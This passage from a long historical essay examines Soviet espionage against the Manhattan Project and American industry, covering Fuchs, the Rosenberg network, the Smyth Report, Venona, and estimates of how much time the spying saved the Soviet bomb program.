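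The scientists also wanted confirmation because they believed they might be shot if the first test failed. Peierls, who had brought Fuchs into the British project, reviewed Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books in 1995 and wrote that Stalin and Beria had a list ready of project leaders to arrest. Holloway says that nobody has ever found such a list and doubts it existed, but he thinks the story shows what the scientists expected.

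### Checking stolen work

Accounts differ on how many Soviet scientists saw the stolen papers. Schweber and Wellerstein, following Gordin, say that only Beria and Kurchatov had access to everything. According to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Kurchatov could show documents to his deputies with Pervukhin's authorization, and several leading scientists were well informed about Western work. They included Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, and Isaak Kikoin, who worked on enrichment. Both accounts can be true if the Soviets compartmentalized the American secrets much as Groves had, with each deputy seeing mainly the papers on his own field.

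Most other scientists on the project did not know about the stolen material. Kurchatov could not tell them where his information came from, so some assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems, and others credited him with remarkable intuition. Holloway says it was awkward when the truth came out around the end of the Soviet Union, because people who thought they had done the work themselves learned that Khariton had known much of it all along.

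This secrecy forced the Soviets to redo work the Americans had already done. A physicist could not justify a measurement by saying a spy had supplied it, so someone had to repeat it. Distrust had the same effect. Khariton's group checked every part of Fuchs's description, and separate teams worked on the same questions without contact so that Beria and Kurchatov could compare the results.

It is less clear how much German scientists contributed to the checking. Schweber and Wellerstein call them the core of the parallel effort on the plutonium bomb. A review of Gordin's book in the Jackson Free Press claims that the Soviets were too suspicious to make much use of captured Germans. Holloway's account makes both claims look too strong. He says the Soviet Union took about 200 Germans, who worked on enrichment and some other parts of the project. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, was so important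 to the production of uranium metal that he was made a Hero of Socialist Labor.

Kurchatov also tested the stolen information against what he could learn elsewhere. Late in 1945 the Soviets put a list of questions to Niels Bohr. *Kurchatov's Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning* (Kurchatov, 1945) reports that Bohr's answer about how the Americans obtained uranium-235 completely satisfied Kikoin, who had asked the question. Kurchatov wanted three theorists, including Lev Landau, to analyze a remark Bohr had made about how effectively a bomb uses its uranium.

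### The Smyth Report

The American government itself published some of the most useful information in the Smyth Report of August 1945. The report, by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, left out the bomb's design and many technical details, but it revealed the scale of the effort and described the methods of separating isotopes. Leo Szilard complained that it "clearly indicates the road" any other country would have to take.

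Gordin describes three Soviet uses for the book. It was a general guide to separation methods, a checklist of the problems engineers would have to solve, and a primer for the thousands of people drafted into the project. The third use shows an advantage of published over stolen information. Kurchatov had to hide Fuchs's papers from most of his staff, but anyone on the project could read Smyth's book.

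Groves approved the release of the Smyth Report because he thought the valuable secrets were the advanced technical ones. His critics thought a general outline would save a rival more time, and Gordin considers them "more right than wrong". The Jackson Free Press review goes further and says openly published American reports helped the Soviets most. Barton Bernstein, another historian in the symposium, is more cautious. He says it remains unclear how much the report sped up the Soviet bomb, because so much about the Soviet project is still secret. The report's effect is also hard to separate from that of the spying, since the Soviets used stolen papers to fill the gaps Smyth had left.

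State custody partly explains this disclosure. One reason officials published was that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such an important matter, and a private company would have felt less obliged to tell them. But officials also wanted to make clear what people could and could not discuss, because journalists and tens of thousands of former workers were about to start talking. A company with as many employees would have had the same problem.

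### Ore, reactors and industry

In August 1945 the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the bomb but did not know where it would get the uranium to make one. It had not looked seriously for ore on its own territory. During the war Kurchatov had asked the United States for eight tons each of uranium oxide and uranium salts under Lend-Lease, the American program of aid to its allies. Groves worried that a refusal would reveal the Manhattan Project, so he sent 1,000 pounds of salts and two pounds of metal. The shipment helped Kurchatov with his experiments, according to the historian Ethan Pollock, and Stalin already knew about the project.

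Germany provided much more. In May 1945 Khariton and Kikoin went there with a Soviet search party and found about 100 tons of uranium oxide. Kurchatov said this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviets discovered large uranium deposits in the Ore Mountains, in their zone of Germany, and Eastern Europe became the early project's main source of uranium.

Mining and building required an enormous workforce. Holloway estimates that the Soviet project had about 1,000 people, or fewer, in early 1945. Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000:

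| Work | People in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | about 200,000 |
| Prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | more than 100,000 |
| Construction | more than 200,000 |
| The weapons laboratory, enrichment plants, plutonium production and similar work | about 100,000 |

Prisoners mined ore in Central Asia and put up the building for the first plutonium production reactor. According to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a study based on Russian publications, hundreds of research institutes, design bureaus and factories took part. Although spies could describe the materials needed, Soviet factories still had to produce very pure graphite and uranium metal in large quantities.

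The production reactor started in June 1948. At some point the Soviets had to shut it down for a year because of technical problems. Kurchatov had promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin to say that the project would miss that date.

### The test of August 29, 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949, with a force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had decided to copy the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. Stalin also thought the American path would be the fastest and most reliable. The Department of Energy calls the Soviet device "virtually identical" in design to the one tested at Trinity. Holloway thinks it was probably not an exact copy, because making one would have cost more.

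Beria still did not trust his scientists after the explosion. He drove out to find Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist who had been an official observer at the American tests of 1946, and asked whether the Soviet explosion had looked the same.

An American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactivity from the Soviet test five days later. The test shocked Washington. Groves had given several forecasts of how long the American monopoly would last before settling on about 20 years. Gordin says that Groves, an engineer, thought pure science mattered little beside the industrial work. Industry was indeed the Soviets' main difficulty, but Groves badly underestimated how fast a dictatorship could overcome it by putting the bomb ahead of almost everything else.

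### How much time did spying save?

At one extreme, a book review published by the CIA calls the 1949 test the "direct result" of Soviet infiltration of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet scientists who built the bomb strongly disagreed with such claims. *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejects the idea that spies deserve the credit for the first Soviet bomb. *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993) describes a lecture in which both men pointed to Soviet physicists' achievements before 1941.

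Both sides had reputations to protect. The dispute grew in the early 1990s, when veterans of Soviet intelligence started publicizing their part in the project. One of them, Anatolii Yatskov, had helped run the channel from Los Alamos and gave Visgin's journal the documents it published. Khariton had spent decades as the bomb's chief designer, but in a book quoted by *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, he acknowledged that the spying had saved time and helped avoid a failure at the first test.

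Flerov also thought the espionage had helped, but not very much. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) recounts an interview in which he said Soviet scientists still had to work everything out and make the explosives, reactors and plutonium themselves.

| Who | Effect of the spying | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Saved at least 12–18 months | Two histories, one of them Holloway's |
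| Flerov | Saved one or two years at most | His experience in the Soviet project |
| Holloway | Saved two to three years, since the Soviets could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it | His judgment of Soviet science and industry |
| Gordin | May have saved no time, but removed much uncertainty | The effort the Soviets spent on checking |

These four figures are informed guesses, and none comes from a detailed model of how the project would have gone without spies. Two of them are not independent, because the Department of Energy relied partly on Holloway.

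Gordin's doubt draws attention to the real work of checking a stolen design, but checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. The Soviets' long wait for plutonium is a better reason to suspect that the design saved them little time. They had Fuchs's description of the bomb in June 1945, but the production reactor did not start until three years later. If Soviet physicists could have worked out implosion themselves by the time the plutonium was ready, the stolen design saved them no time.

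Los Alamos took about 15 months to get from discovering the plutonium problem to the Trinity test. Without the stolen information, Soviet physicists would have had to start later than they did, after their experimental reactor gave them some plutonium to measure, and they had fewer resources. They might have finished by 1949, but a delay of a year or two seems more likely. If they had given up on implosion, they would have had to wait until at least 1951 for enough enriched uranium for a gun bomb, and perhaps longer, since the enrichment work also used stolen information. Holloway's dates therefore look reasonable, though they may be somewhat late.

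Kurchatov said the 100 tons of uranium oxide from Germany saved a year on the first reactor. If he was right, that one search for material may have saved about as much time as all the spying did by the lowest estimate.

Even getting the bomb slightly sooner could have mattered. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from intervening. Without the spying, the Korean War might have come later or not at all. This is possible, but it assumes the bomb was decisive for Stalin, who told others that atomic weapons did not win wars.

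### What the Soviets could use

The American and Soviet governments received the MAUD Committee's findings at almost the same time in 1941, but only the Americans had the money, safety and spare industrial capacity to do much with them.

Soviet physicists were good enough to use the information once they had the resources. In 1941 Zeldovich and Khariton, starting from a paper Peierls had published openly, calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235, close to the MAUD Committee's figure. A country without physicists of that quality could have received all 10,000 pages and still been unable to tell a sound design from a planted one.

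Stolen information could also mislead people who were capable of using it. In 1948 Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. The Soviets gave them to a group under Zeldovich but not to a second group under Igor Tamm, which included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov. The American ideas were wrong. Sakharov, working without them, came up with the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

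If Stalin had never ordered a crash program, the stolen papers would have been much less useful to Moscow, even though the Army's security would have been just as bad. What a country gains from spying therefore depends on its own capacity to use what it learns as well as on the target's security, so the results of Soviet spying are an unreliable measure of how well the Army guarded the bomb.

A government's capacity to use information also complicates the attraction claim, because it gives the government's intelligence service more reason to collect it. The NKGB built up its effort against the bomb from 1943, once Kurchatov's laboratory existed to use the results. In the autumn of 1945, as Stalin gave Kurchatov the people and money he had been asking for, the NKGB planned new scientific stations abroad. American custody of the bomb had not changed, but the Soviet Union was starting to build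 factories, and its engineers needed to know how the American ones worked.

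## Were private industry and other programs spied on too?

Soviet spies were stealing secrets from American factories before the discovery of fission. According to the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, Soviet intelligence sent people to the United States only occasionally during the 1920s, mostly to watch anti-Soviet exiles. The two countries established diplomatic relations in 1933, which gave Soviet officers a large consulate in New York and an embassy in Washington to work from. Stalin was trying to industrialize quickly, and the officers' main task was to steal industrial processes so that Soviet engineers would not have to reinvent them. They also had sources in the State Department and the Treasury, but these were a lower priority.

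Private companies were the main target in the 1930s, so a technology doesn't need to be in state custody to attract foreign spies. State custody could still increase an interest that already exists. Testing this requires comparing the bomb with private targets of similar value and secrecy.

### Amtorg, Gold and the technical line

Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, opened in 1924 and gave Soviet engineers ordinary business reasons to visit American plants and talk to their staff. It also gave spies a cover. Gaik Ovakimian, who came to the United States in 1933 to collect scientific and technical intelligence, posed as an Amtorg engineer.

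Dallin (1955), in *Die Vereinigten Staaten*, wrote that Amtorg and the Soviet Purchasing Commission were mainly responsible for gathering information on the American war industry, while other networks handled military and political spying. He wrote long before Venona became public, and this division looks too simple, since American Communists with no ties to Soviet trade also supplied a great deal of information about war production.

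Harry Gold, later Fuchs's courier, started by passing commercial secrets to the Soviets in the mid-1930s, when he was a chemist at a Philadelphia sugar company and gave them its methods for making industrial solvents. Later he collected material from other people in industry. The United States government neither owned nor guarded these processes.

Some early targets were more directly related to weapons. Jones York, who worked in the California aircraft industry, told the FBI in 1950 that he had passed secrets since the mid-1930s. They included plans for an engine he had designed and papers on Northrop's newest fighter. The Soviets also targeted government offices. Vassiliev's *Black Notebook* contains his copy of a list of Soviet agents in the United States as of December 15, 1933, including a secretary in a government aviation department who had supplied drawings.

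The NKGB added the bomb to this existing work. Its technical line, which handled science and industry, already had officers and couriers in New York. The courier who heard Hiskey's story worked for this branch, and according to Vassiliev's notes he had taken a six-week laboratory course in bacteriology at Columbia the summer before. He had called on Hiskey that evening hoping to get into bacteriological warfare.

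Industrial espionage in the 1930s is a poor comparison for the Manhattan Project in other respects. A solvent process was worth far less than a bomb. The United States was at peace, companies did little to protect themselves from foreign agents, and the Soviet Union needed almost every kind of industrial knowledge. Soviet spying on these firms shows that private ownership did not deter Moscow, but not whether a private bomb laboratory would have attracted as much effort as the Army's did.

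### Rosenberg's engineers

American industry became a major target of Soviet espionage before American weapons did. Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that until the end of 1941 the Soviets thought, correctly, that Germany and Britain had more advanced military technology than the United States. After the United States entered the war and turned its engineers and factories to weapons, its military secrets became an extremely high priority for Soviet intelligence.

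Julius Rosenberg, who recruited Greenglass and McNutt, spied mainly on radar and other electronics. He and his friend Joel Barr joined the Young Communist League in 1936, and the Army's Signal Corps hired both as engineers in 1940. *Tracking Julius Rosenberg's Lesser Known Associates* (Usdin, 2005) dates their first deliveries to 1941. They worked through Jacob Golos, an American Communist who ran a large network for the NKGB.

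In February 1942 the Army fired Barr because the FBI had found his signature on a Communist candidate's nominating petition. Within two weeks he applied to Western Electric, a private company that made radar for the Army. He said he had left his old job to find a better one, and nobody at the company checked. Less than a month after his dismissal he was working on secret airborne radar.

Barr recruited another engineer, Alfred Sarant. According to Alexander Feklisov, one of their Soviet case officers, the two men copied more than 9,000 pages on over 100 weapons programs in a makeshift microfilm studio in Greenwich Village. Feklisov said Barr's material included blueprints of the SCR-584, a microwave radar, and plans for the M-9, a computer that aimed guns by predicting where a target would be. A decrypted cable from December 1944 confirms that Sarant had handed over 17 drawings of another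 radar, a small part of the total.

Another member of the group, Morton Sobell, had military contracts at General Electric, according to SNAC's *Records of U.S. Attorneys. 1821*, an online guide to archives. William Perl, also a member, supplied thousands of documents from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian government agency. Rosenberg stayed with the Signal Corps until 1945 and inspected weapons plants. At Christmas 1944 he gave Feklisov a proximity fuze, which uses radio to explode a shell near its target. He had stolen it from Emerson Radio, a private firm whose work he inspected.

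None of them held a senior post, which turned out to be an advantage. The Army tried to compartmentalize radar as well as the bomb, by having different institutions design different parts of a system. But Barr and Sarant's job was to work out how to manufacture the whole system. One of Barr's former supervisors told the FBI that engineers in his department had "complete freedom of the plant". That gave Barr and Sarant the same kind of overview as the physicists at Los Alamos.

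### A weapon that stayed with civilians

Of the programs the Army never took over, radar most resembled the bomb project. Bush's civilian office gave up uranium research in 1943 but kept microwave radar, which scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed throughout the war and private companies manufactured. Radar was secret, expensive, and of obvious military value. The same Soviet intelligence service that spied on the bomb project also targeted radar, using some of the same people.

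The NKGB also assigned trained staff to these sources. Vassiliev copied a September 1944 report by Vasily Zarubin, who had run the NKGB's American operations since the start of 1942. Golos ran Rosenberg's group of three engineers but had little time for it, so Zarubin persuaded him to hand it to a Soviet officer from the technical line. Zarubin wrote that the group then worked in a more organized way and delivered valuable material, but he did not say which engineers worked for the Army and which for private companies.

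Barr worked for the Army and then for Western Electric, in the same field and with the same Soviet contacts. Usdin says he gave the NKGB little while he worked for the Army, and his large deliveries came from Western Electric. The increase shows that the NKGB could stay interested in a source after he left the Army's laboratories. It doesn't prove that private firms attract more spies, because Barr's new job gave him access to better secrets.

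But Western Electric was only partly outside state control. The Army was its customer, classified the work and could insist on security measures. One of the Army's own inspectors took the proximity fuze from Emerson. The comparison is therefore between two degrees of state involvement, and a privately developed weapon with no government contract might have attracted less attention.

Radar and the bomb also differed in value. Armies were already using radar in battle, while the bomb was unproven until July 1945, though a working bomb would be much more powerful than any radar set. It's hard to say which a Soviet official should have wanted more in 1943, and the answer probably changed as the bomb came closer to working.

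According to Usdin, the Soviet Union could not use most of the stolen electronics during the war because its factories were struggling to produce enough basic weapons. Much of Barr and Sarant's material went to Admiral Axel Berg, whom Stalin had told to create a radar industry. By 1949 the Soviets were mass-producing copies of the SCR-584 radar. The NKGB supplied Berg with stolen radar designs much as it supplied Kurchatov with stolen bomb designs.

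### Counting by field

The public record contains no full count of Soviet sources by field. Three partial counts give an idea of the proportions:

| What is counted | The bomb | Other technology | Politics and economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of three networks in Zarubin's 1944 report, plus Rosenberg's group | not covered | 3 | 22 |
| Rosenberg and seven named members of his network | 2 | 6 | none |
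| Pages of technical material | about 10,000 from the Manhattan Project | more than 32,000 from Rosenberg's group | not counted |

Zarubin's 22 people were mostly economists and officials in Washington, and several did not know that their information went to the Soviets. He considered seven of them little more than "raw material" because the NKGB had only just made contact with them. He also described his own political work in detail but mentioned the technical line only in passing, so the first row greatly exaggerates the gap between political and technical spying.

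The second row comes from a Nuclear Museum list in which McNutt and Greenglass are the only atomic sources. The list is incomplete, and a group of electrical engineers is unlikely to be typical of Soviet spies. But even though Rosenberg knew that the NKGB wanted bomb sources, most of his people worked on something else.

The page counts are the weakest of the three. Spartacus Educational's *Julius Rosenberg* attributes the 32,000 pages to Feklisov's own claim about what he received between 1943 and 1945. That total includes a 12,000-page design manual for the first American jet fighter, the P-80. If both totals are roughly right, the bomb accounts for less than a quarter of the pages in that row. The count covers only one network outside the bomb project, so the atomic share of all the American technology the Soviets took was probably even smaller.

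The attraction claim is about effort, and the orders and the use of staff are better evidence of effort, though they conflict. Moscow's order of August 1943 ranked the bomb above radar and aircraft, as the attraction claim predicts, but the bomb's greater power would also explain that ranking.

The NKGB did not reorganize its work to focus only on the Army's project. Gold was its only link to Fuchs in early 1944, yet he was still collecting from several industrial sources. According to the Nuclear Museum interview, he was so overworked that he missed a couple of meetings with Fuchs. If the NKGB had been concentrating everything on the Army's project, it would have given Fuchs a courier with no other work.

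Technology was not the NKGB's main business in America either. When Zarubin arrived in January 1942, his principal tasks included finding people who could report on Germany and people to send there. He spent a great deal of time and money looking for people to send and concluded that "in large part it was for nothing". Headquarters had spent much of 1941 demanding work against Russian exiles and followers of Leon Trotsky, Stalin's murdered rival. It also wanted agents inside the FBI. Much of this effort targeted small political groups that had no secrets of strategic value, though some targeted the American government.

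### The spies nobody found

The surviving evidence is uneven enough to distort any comparison between fields. The Department of Defense's *Venona*, an internal history of the codebreaking, estimates how many cables the NKGB sent from New York to Moscow each year and how many the codebreakers translated:

| Year | Cables sent | Translated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 721 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1942 | 1,277 | 23 | 1.8% |
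| 1943 | 1,356 | 205 | 15% |
| 1944 | 860 | 418 | 48.6% |
| 1945 | 1,199 | 51 | 4.2% |

Venona probably understates the atomic share of Soviet espionage by the end of the war. About 60 percent of the translated cables come from 1944, and most of the 1943 translations are from May, June and July. In those years Rosenberg's group was busy and the NKGB was only beginning to find bomb sources in America. Almost all the traffic between Moscow and London is also missing, and London supplied most of the atomic intelligence until 1944. Venona is no help with the commercial spying of the 1930s.

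Criminal investigations distort the record in the opposite direction. The FBI had identified Barr as a Communist in 1941 but did not seriously consider that he might be a spy. It learned about the radar thefts by investigating atomic espionage. Fuchs led investigators to Gold, Gold led them to Greenglass, and Greenglass named Rosenberg and later Barr. An engineer who stole radar plans but knew no atomic spies was much less likely to be found.

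Someone who stole a dye or solvent process before the war had an even better chance of not being caught. The victim might never notice, and Congress did not make stealing trade secrets a specific federal crime until 1996. Historians have also looked harder for atomic spies than for any others. The record therefore probably understates spying on private industry more than spying on the bomb, which makes the comparison somewhat worse for the attraction claim than the figures suggest.

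Without the GRU's files, nobody can say what share of its work was atomic, so including it could shift the overall balance between atomic and other spying in either direction. Arthur Adams delivered a very large amount of material on the bomb. But as a military service, the GRU was also naturally interested in conventional weapons, and Haynes thinks it probably used George Koval as an industrial spy before the Army happened to send him to Oak Ridge.

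### Did Germany and Japan try?

Neither Germany nor Japan got a source inside the Manhattan Project, which is evidence against the idea that state custody attracts spies.

Germany's prewar spy network in the United States reached private industry. Hermann Lang, who worked for the company that made the Norden bombsight, passed its plans to Germany in the late 1930s. The bombsight helped crews drop bombs accurately from high altitude, and it was one of the most closely guarded American devices of its time. The Soviet spies Barr and Sarant later had access to its specifications too, according to Usdin.

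Lang's network did not last long enough to test the attraction claim. The FBI was running one of its members, William Sebold, as a double agent, and broke up the network in the summer of 1941, about a year before the Army created the Manhattan District. Courts convicted 33 people, and Germany had few agents left in the country to spy on the Army's project when it began.

Germany and Japan had also lost their diplomatic cover. The United States closed the German consulates in June 1941, and Japanese diplomats could no longer work in the country after Pearl Harbor. Soviet intelligence officers could still work from consulates, a trading company and a purchasing commission because the Soviet Union was an ally.

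Communist sympathies helped the Soviets, but Germany and Japan had almost no sympathizers with access to the Manhattan Project. Many of the project's leading physicists were refugees from fascism, and some had joined because they feared a German bomb.

Lack of access explains why these countries failed, but they probably also tried less hard. In mid-1942 Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, concluded from talks with physicists that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. A committee of Japanese physicists decided in 1943 that even the United States would probably not build one before the war ended. Governments that believed this had little reason to risk scarce agents spying on a bomb project. Several German physicists in British captivity at first refused to believe the news about Hiroshima.

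The evidence on German spying is limited but useful. Army investigators found no Axis spying on the project, although they also missed the Soviet spies at Los Alamos. After Germany's defeat, the Allies could question its intelligence officers and read many of its captured files, and no German spy on the bomb project came to light. The Russian archives are mostly closed, so an undiscovered Soviet success is more likely than an undiscovered German one.

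This is weak evidence against the attraction claim. The Army's takeover did not visibly draw German or Japanese attention to the project, but the two countries may not have known about it, and they had little means of responding if they did. The difference in what each government believed is more informative. Moscow took the British reports seriously enough to ask for more, while Speer and the Japanese committee did not expect a bomb in time.

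### Value, signal or access?

Soviet spying on private companies best fits the explanation that governments choose targets by what they think they can gain. In the 1930s the Soviet Union wanted industrial processes because it was building industry, and once American weapons improved, it wanted those. The explanation also fits Germany, which seems to have made little effort to learn about an atomic bomb because it did not expect one to be ready in time for use in the war.

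The signal explanation accounts for less of the evidence. Heavy spending and secrecy may well have drawn Soviet attention to radar and the bomb, but the Soviets also stole sugar-company solvents, about which the American government had sent no signal. For the wartime programs, it is hard to tell whether the Soviets were responding to a program's value or to the signal, because the United States spent the most on the weapons it expected to matter.

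Which secrets the Soviets got depended largely on where their sources worked. The NKGB got radar secrets from Western Electric because Barr, who already had a link to Golos, found a job there after the Army fired him. But access doesn't explain why Moscow gave the bomb priority over radar in 1943, when it had better sources on radar.

Moscow's decision to rank the bomb above radar is the only part of this comparison that could still support the attraction claim, because the Army controlled the bomb project but not radar development. But Moscow may also have ranked the bomb higher because it was expected to be able to destroy a city, a power that NKGB officers mentioned when they reported to their minister in 1944.

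## Did civilian control after 1946 change the targeting?

On January 1, 1947, the Army handed the American bomb program to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. If Army control had been drawing Soviet spies to the bomb, Moscow should have lost some of its interest once the Army left. Because the Commission was also part of the state, comparing the periods before and after the handover can test the effect of military control but not of public ownership. How much Moscow obtained is also a poor measure of its interest, since the flow of secrets from American laboratories had nearly stopped more than a year before the handover.

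### Two defectors

Igor Gouzenko was a GRU cipher clerk at the Soviet Embassy in Ottawa. On September 5, 1945, he walked out with more than 100 secret documents, which exposed Alan Nunn May among others. British police arrested May in March 1946. He pleaded guilty and received ten years in prison.

Elizabeth Bentley went to the FBI in the autumn of 1945. She had been a courier for Jacob Golos and had taken over his networks when he died in 1943. Most of the people she named worked in Washington, but one was Abraham Brothman, a chemical engineer who had also supplied Harry Gold. Her evidence put the FBI one contact away from Gold, the courier who had met both Fuchs and Greenglass.

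Moscow had already begun to pull back. On September 8 headquarters warned its New York and London officers that American and British counterintelligence were taking new steps to protect atomic research. It told them to break off contact with Gold, Broda and Norwood for two or three months. The order in Vassiliev's notes doesn't mention Gouzenko, although it came three days after he left the embassy. Headquarters soon made an exception so that Gold could meet Fuchs on September 19. In early October the FBI held another Soviet source, a physicist with the cover name "Huron", for three days, claiming it had mistaken him for an escaped mental patient. On October 27 Moscow suspended contact with Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Rosenberg and Gold.

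A 1950 Soviet report gives Gouzenko's defection as the reason for the general order to stop running agents in the United States. By the end of December 1945, headquarters also knew that Bentley had exposed Brothman, and it told Gold to stay away from him. But Gold had lost his job and was no longer getting Soviet money, so he went to work for Brothman and told him his real name. Gold's Soviet handler discovered this a year later, ordered him to quit and then left the country. Soviet intelligence did not contact Gold again until 1949.

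The NKGB was still planning its new scientific stations abroad that autumn, so its ambitions were growing while its supply of secrets dried up.

### A civilian agency with stricter secrecy

Congress and the scientists were meanwhile arguing over who should control atomic energy. The War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which many of the project's younger scientists considered warlike and too secretive. A Soviet source in Washington with the cover name "Mole" reported that Oppenheimer supported the bill, hoping to influence policy through the War Department, while Leo Szilard and others opposed it publicly. Moscow therefore knew about the dispute, but nothing in the orders Vassiliev copied suggests that this affected what it wanted from its spies.

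The supporters of civilian control won, and President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. By then the public had learned about the Canadian spy ring, and Congress had made the secrecy rules much tougher than the bill's sponsors first intended. The act put five civilian commissioners in charge. It also created a category called "restricted data", which covered information about making atomic weapons, producing their explosive material or using that material for power. As usually read, the act made such information secret from the moment anyone thought of it, whether or not an official had classified it. Giving it away to help a foreign country could bring 20 years in prison, and a jury could recommend death if the offender had meant to injure the United States.

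The act also required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of employees before they could see restricted data. The commission made the final decision, as Groves had, but it was less willing to take risks. In 1954 it withdrew the clearance that Groves had insisted on giving Oppenheimer, though nobody had shown that he was a spy.

State custody became more complete after the Army left. The government now owned the explosive material and the plants that made it, and it had a secrecy law written for this one technology. If state custody itself attracts spies, the new arrangement should have attracted at least as many as the old one.

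### What Moscow still wanted

Fuchs went back to Britain in 1946 to work at Harwell, the government's new atomic research center, and Soviet intelligence lost track of him again. An officer looking for the agreed meeting place in London complained that the site did not match its description. Fuchs had gone to the right place and found nobody. He then asked German Communists to help him reach the Soviets, much as Hall had gone looking for an official in New York. Moscow feared that he was under surveillance and sent word that it had not forgotten him, but no courier met him until July 1947.

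That September Fuchs met a Soviet officer in a London pub, who offered him £200. Fuchs said that he and his colleagues had read about the Nunn May case and how Soviet officers use money to tie sources to them. He said he would accept the money to prove his loyalty, then gave half of it back because people would notice if he suddenly had so much.

Two months later Fuchs traveled to the United States as an adviser to the British delegation at a conference on exchanging atomic information. According to a Soviet report, he brought back highly valuable material on existing bombs and on the hydrogen bomb. In February 1949 he supplied information on the bombs the Americans had tested the year before at Eniwetok, in the Pacific. The civilian commission was losing secrets the same way the Army had, through a British scientist whom Britain had cleared.

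Harwell did look for Communists. It dismissed three junior researchers in the spring of 1948, and when Fuchs then missed his meetings, Moscow considered bringing him to the Soviet Union. He reappeared in July with an innocent explanation: his institute was about to start a new reactor and had told the staff not to travel far. He met his Soviet contact for the last time on April 1, 1949.

Greenglass left the Army in 1946 and joined Rosenberg's small company in New York. In March 1948 headquarters asked whether he could return to Los Alamos, which the commission now controlled. Rosenberg thought a return would look natural, since the company was doing badly and Greenglass needed a better income. By December headquarters had decided that he was too poorly educated to get a useful job there. It turned instead to the University of Chicago, where some of his former Los Alamos colleagues worked.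 In June 1949 it offered to pay for his studies there and give him $125 a month. He was to make friends and write a report every two months, but not recruit anyone.

Chicago rejected Greenglass's application because it had no places left. Ruth was also pregnant and refused to leave her doctor. Greenglass took a night job at the Arma Corporation, a private company in Brooklyn. There he worked on a device that also greatly interested Moscow, a radar that kept a tank's gun pointed at its target.

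Donald Maclean, who had reported on the British bomb plans in 1941, held a more senior position. According to the Department of Energy, he was a British liaison with the commission in 1947 and 1948. But he was already a Soviet agent when the British government gave him that role, so it is better evidence of Soviet access than of targeting.

Soviet intelligence clearly remained interested after the Army's departure. It is harder to tell whether that interest rose or fell, because the volume Vassiliev saw on the bomb ends in 1945. The later orders come from the files on Fuchs and Greenglass and cover only part of what Soviet intelligence was trying to do.

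### How the codebreakers found Fuchs

Soviet clerks hid each message by adding random numbers from a pad that only the sender and recipient were supposed to have. Nobody can break such a message if the numbers are used only once, but the Soviets made extra copies of some pages. When American codebreakers found two messages that used the same numbers, they could cancel the numbers out and begin to recover the text. The Department of Defense history calls this breakdown "a most peculiar one" because the Soviet clerks themselves had made very few mistakes.

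One decrypted cable from June 1944 mentioned a report on fluctuations by a source called "Rest". In 1949 the FBI found that Fuchs had written a paper matching that description. By then he had been spying for eight years and had stopped or was about to.

Venona was even less useful for detecting spying on the new commission. The codebreakers read 24 of the 1946 messages on the San Francisco link, but they found no usable matches for that year in the New York or Washington traffic. Few spies are known from the commission's first years, but that may be only because the best tool for finding them no longer worked.

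The British could not reveal the Venona decryptions in court, so they needed Fuchs to confess. He did so in January 1950, after several interviews with an MI5 officer, and was sentenced to 14 years in prison. In 1960 he told two KGB officers in a Moscow restaurant that the British had no evidence they could have used against him. He said he had confessed because he had come to doubt Soviet policy, especially toward the new Communist states of Eastern Europe. Fuchs was explaining himself to the people he had let down, but his claim about the evidence fits what is known about Venona.

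The usual account, that Fuchs led the FBI to Gold, is broadly right, but Bentley deserves some of the credit. Brothman had named Gold when the FBI questioned him in 1947, and agents had searched Gold's apartment and questioned him. They came back a year later, then left him alone until Fuchs confessed. By Fuchs's account, he saw a film of Gold walking in the street and would not admit to knowing him. He identified Gold only in a second film, made after Gold was in jail.

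Soviet intelligence saw that Greenglass was next. In April 1950 it proposed moving the family to Czechoslovakia, but Ruth was recovering from severe burns, and she gave birth in May. When the FBI arrested Gold that month, Moscow told the family to leave at once through Mexico and provided money. On June 7 Greenglass noticed that he was under surveillance and stayed at home. The FBI picked him up about a week later, and he confessed and implicated his brother-in-law.

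A jury convicted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1951, and the government executed them on June 19, 1953. Greenglass cooperated and received 15 years, and prosecutors never charged Ruth. According to the Department of Energy, officials probably hoped the death sentences would persuade the Rosenbergs to name other spies, but neither did.

### Why Hall was never charged

The FBI learned about Theodore Hall from Venona in the early 1950s, but unlike Fuchs and Greenglass, he admitted nothing. Without a confession, prosecutors would have had to reveal the codebreaking in open court. The government did not want to do that, and because Hall seemed to have stopped spying, it dropped the case. The Army had made a similar choice with Clarence Hiskey in 1944.

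Keeping Venona secret may have achieved less than officials hoped, because Kim Philby, a Soviet agent inside British intelligence, knew about the codebreaking by 1949. But not everyone in Moscow seems to have known. In December 1953 Soviet intelligence drafted a request to question Beria, then under arrest, about whether he had betrayed Fuchs, and wrote that the reasons for Fuchs's exposure were still unclear.

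### Why did the Soviets get less after 1945?

Exposure by defectors best explains the sudden drop. Moscow cut off its most valuable atomic sources in October 1945, while the Army still ran the program, and its officers later blamed Gouzenko's defection. Army security was also improving. After his September trip, Gold reported that many more agents were checking people arriving in Santa Fe. But he still left with Fuchs's papers, so tighter security had not yet stopped the leak.

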